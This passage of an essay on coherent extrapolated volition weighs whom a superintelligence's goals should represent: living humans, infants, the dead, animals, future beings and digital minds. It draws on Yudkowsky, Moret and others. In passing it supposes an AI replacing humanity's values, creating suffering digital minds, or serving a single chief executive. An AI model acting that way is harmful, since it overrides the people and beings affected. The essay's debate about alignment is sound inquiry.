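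Most of these reasons also apply to some animals. Pigs will live in the future the AI shapes, and many dog owners would take offence on behalf of their dogs. An isolated tribe, by contrast, has no relatives who could complain to the programmers.

Strangeness doesn't clearly separate infants from animals. An infant would normally grow into an ordinary adult, while a calf would grow into a cow, but Yudkowsky's own super-infant argument leaves that development out of the infant's volition. Without it, an extrapolated infant may be as strange as an extrapolated calf.

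A better reason to treat infants and other mammals differently is that infants are few. Children under one make up less than 2% of humanity, so adults could outvote them however strange their wishes were, whereas other mammals probably outnumber humans many times over. This is a good reason to limit other mammals' influence, but not to exclude them. A designer could give all other mammals together the same share of influence as infants.

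Yudkowsky accepts that the wishes of the dead would be less alien than those of any other group he leaves out. Some of the dead contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky leaves them out because "the people who are still alive" is a simple group to agree on. If most extrapolated people want to include the late physicist Leo Szilard, they can add him later, and he can't object in the meantime.

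A stronger reason might be that the dead won't experience anything the AI does. Dworkin argued, though, that Margo's critical interests outlast her memory of them, and someone who agrees might think that a woman who spent her life protecting a forest still has an interest in it after she dies. Even then, an AI would have to reconstruct her wishes from letters and other people's memories, much as a predictor would for S. Giving the dead equal votes would also leave the living with only about 7% of the total, since by common estimates more than 100 billion people have died and 8 billion are alive.

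Cryonics patients make the boundary between the living and the dead less simple than Yudkowsky suggests. The law treats them as dead, but he counts those who could be revived among the powerless living. People may not know which patients could be revived before the AI starts.

### A line that people could agree on

Yudkowsky's case for including all living humans equally therefore depends heavily on what people could agree to. He thinks their equal inclusion is a *Schelling point*, an option people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but forgot to arrange a place might both go to the main station. Agreement should be easier before anyone knows what the volitions will recommend. At that stage, Alice has little chance of persuading Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow only her volition, so she may as well accept everyone's.

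A commenter under the Arbital page doubts that any one line is so obvious. In the commenter's example, five people each propose a different rule:

| Person | Who should have weight |
|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person, equally |
| Bob | Every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, equally |
| Carol, who is rich | People, in proportion to their present influence |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived, equally |
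| Evelyn, who has many children | People who would have existed in future generations |

The commenter thinks none of these is so clearly the natural choice that it would settle the argument. If the aim is to prevent conflict, they add, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people the project needs. A superintelligence might make people who want a happy, normal life rich enough not to mind, but those who want the whole world to be a certain way would still be competing for the same resources.

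This is a serious problem for an argument based on cooperation. The best reply is that any unequal rule encourages people to haggle over their share, and meanwhile somebody may rush to build an AI that serves only themselves. It is also easy to check whether an AI's instructions count each living human once. But an online critique called *CEV* argues that power politics, economics and Darwinian selection decide what happens, not moral philosophers. If so, isolated tribes are only slightly more likely than pigs to get a say.

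Some defenders of a human base think the complaint about animals confuses morality with bargaining. In their view, each person would prefer the future to follow their own values, and shares control only because they need other people's cooperation. Humans form a natural coalition because they will decide what the AI cares about, and nobody needs a pig's cooperation. So leaving pigs out of the base doesn't imply that pigs don't matter, since anyone who cares about them brings that concern into the coalition.

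The coalition argument explains why pigs have no vote, but not why an orphaned infant has one, or why a shepherd's wishes count as much as a president's. It also has the odd consequence that a powerful AI could join the coalition by being able to bargain, even if it felt nothing, while an animal that feels pain could never join.

Yudkowsky still recommends using living humans as the base, though he does not claim they are the ideal one. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls them "the obvious default coordination point". Other beings would have some influence because living people care about them, or would care if they knew more. The supplement also treats the question as mostly a distraction for now, because nobody can yet give a superintelligence any chosen goal, and arguing over who should control one may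 encourage countries to race to build it.

### Including every being that may be sentient

Moret thinks relying on people's concern for animals is too risky. He proposes *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition*, which includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being *sentient* (able to have good or bad experiences). He doesn't require certainty, because he thinks some chance of harming a being is worse than no chance.

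Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates the volition of only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Extrapolated men might care about women as much as about themselves. But they might not, and women would then suffer, so nobody should accept this plan if an AI could extrapolate everyone's volition. Moret thinks extrapolating only humans' volition puts animals in the same position, or a worse one. People tend to care more about those similar to them, and they already keep and kill enormous numbers of animals in factory farms. If men had treated women that way, we would trust men's extrapolated volition even less.

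The comparison especially weakens the argument that humans can add mammals later. Yudkowsky says that if extrapolated humans decide not to protect mammals unconditionally, then protecting them unconditionally wasn't right. A defender of the men-only plan could say the same about women, and hardly anyone would be persuaded. Pigs do differ from women in that they can't say what they want, so their extrapolated wishes would depend much more on how the designer extrapolates them. But the same is true of infants, and Yudkowsky includes them.

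Moret's other main argument is about how many animals and digital minds could suffer. A civilization with a superintelligence might settle other planets and take wildlife with it, either on purpose, because people love nature, or by accident, on badly cleaned spacecraft. Moret thinks suffering may outweigh pleasure in most wild animals' lives. The AI might also run detailed simulations of evolution, or build useful subprograms that can suffer. Digital minds are easy to copy, and wild populations maintain themselves without anyone's help. People may also be unsure whether these beings suffer, whereas humans who suffer can say so and fight back.

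Even a small chance of such an outcome could matter a great deal. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 trillion suffering beings gives an expected number of 10 billion, more than the number of humans alive.

Animals could keep suffering even if nobody is cruel. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post ASI futures* asks how confident anyone can be that no living person's extrapolated volition would want parts of the Earth kept in a natural state, or an endless life in the countryside among unmodified animals. Yudkowsky expects a small group with strong feelings to be able to protect animals. But a small group that loves wild nature could use the same influence to preserve it, including its parasites and winter starvation.

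### How future beings would enter

People and animals not yet born create a further difficulty, because which of them will exist depends on what the AI does. Moret proposes that at each moment, the AI should do what the beings alive at that moment would want if their wishes were extrapolated. When new beings come into existence, they join the base and influence what the AI does next.

Suppose 100 people vote 60 to 40 to stock an empty planet with wildlife. The future animals have no say. Once they exist and some are starving, their wishes count too, and Moret expects the AI to help them because so many beings would want so strongly not to suffer. His rule lets the beings whose wishes already count decide whether to create new ones. He thinks they will be careful because they know the newcomers will share control.

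But it may also give them a reason to create allies. The 60 people could vote to create 100 digital minds that agree with them about everything, and would then have 160 votes to their opponents' 40. Moret expects extrapolated beings to know better than to hand control to minds with worthless, easily satisfied wishes, but the 60 would not think their own wishes worthless. His rule prevents the AI from adding voters on its own initiative, but it doesn't stop a majority from adding them.

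The rule also protects new beings only once they exist. Until then, their suffering counts only if someone already in the base cares about it, which is the same weakness Moret finds in CEV.

### Predators, squirrels and accidents

Moret answers the worry that including lions in the base might give an AI violent goals by arguing that the lions' victims would be included too, and that the desire to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This is a good answer about predators, because their prey usually outnumber them, but it is less reassuring about volitions that are strange rather than violent.

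A squirrel's volition, for example, would be hard to extrapolate. One of CEV's four changes makes people more like who they wish they were, and a squirrel presumably has no wish about what kind of squirrel to be. Moret admits that nobody knows what squirrels would want after extrapolation, but he thinks every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones.

If that is all we know about squirrels, a designer could serve their interests without giving them votes. Gabriel suggests using sentient beings' objective interests to limit what an AI could do on anyone's instructions. This would address much of Moret's worry, because the squirrels' protection would no longer depend on how much humans cared about them. But if the designer set the limit wrongly, neither squirrels nor humans could correct it by changing what they wanted.

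*Positive Alignment*, a 2026 paper whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also extends an AI's goal beyond humans. It proposes that AI systems support "human and ecological flourishing", with many separate bodies overseeing them. But an ecosystem can flourish while many of its animals go hungry, and people would still choose their AI systems' goals.

Giving a vote to every being that may be sentient would also require deciding how much each vote counts. Suppose there are a million insects for every human, and each insect has a 1% chance of being sentient. If everyone in the base counts equally, humans have about one vote in a million. If each insect counts for only 1% of a human, the insects still outweigh humans by 10,000 to one. The principle that a small chance of sentience is enough for inclusion doesn't determine how much weight each being should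 get.

Moret's proposal may seem undemocratic, because most people would probably vote against giving animals this much influence. He replies that in a democracy, everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests represented, and a superintelligence would affect animals. He also argues that following popular opinion in earlier generations would have left out many people whom it now seems cruel to exclude. Yudkowsky's test of not being a jerk would therefore have produced different results in different centuries.

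Moret also answers Roman Yampolskiy's fear that CEV would replace humanity. Yampolskiy argues that if an AI quickly adopted the values people would have after millions of steps of extrapolation, present people might find those values unacceptable, and the AI would have to change or replace them. Moret replies that the AI would extrapolate models of minds rather than change the minds themselves, so a squirrel in the base could remain an ordinary squirrel in a wood. He thinks it very unlikely that better-informed versions of everyone would choose to kill the originals.

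Moret's own objections to his proposal are stronger than some of these. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. A programming error could reverse the goal, so that the AI gave sentient beings the opposite of what they wanted. Trying to include animals might provoke a backlash that left them worse off than if nobody had tried. For these reasons, he concludes only that his version would be much better if it worked as intended, and leaves open whether anyone should try to build it.

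### Choosing the first base

Yudkowsky lets Fred say which desires belong in his volition, but nobody can settle who belongs in the base the same way, because asking anyone whether pigs belong means first deciding that their answer counts. Gabriel finds the same problem in methods that learn values from data or from moral experts, since somebody still has to choose the data or the experts.

A designer might hope to find a base that would approve of itself. Let C(B) be the set of beings that the members of a base B would choose to include after extrapolation. The designer would then look for a base that satisfies

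C(B) = B

But many bases could pass this test. A chief executive who wants sole control would choose a base containing only himself. Humans might choose all humans and nobody else, and all sentient beings together might choose to keep everyone. Applying C repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Humans might add apes, and humans and apes together might add pigs, but the chief executive would never add anyone.

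The designer therefore needs another reason to prefer one starting point, and people disagree about what that reason should be. In an online discussion of *Moral Alignment*, one writer urges people to widen their circle of concern instead of locking in human supremacy. Another replies that the universe contains no built-in standard of fairness.

Yudkowsky tests whether a procedure is good by asking what the ancient Greeks could have built without ruining the future. If they had programmed in their values directly, he says, the AI would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. CEV is supposed to avoid this by letting people outgrow their mistakes. But if the Athenians had used CEV and followed his advice to draw a simple line around everyone in the current political process, they would have extrapolated only adult male citizens. The future of women and slaves would then have depended on whether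 the citizens' extrapolated volitions wanted to include them. Yudkowsky thinks the simple line is obviously all living humans, but this is obvious only to people who already think that women and slaves count.
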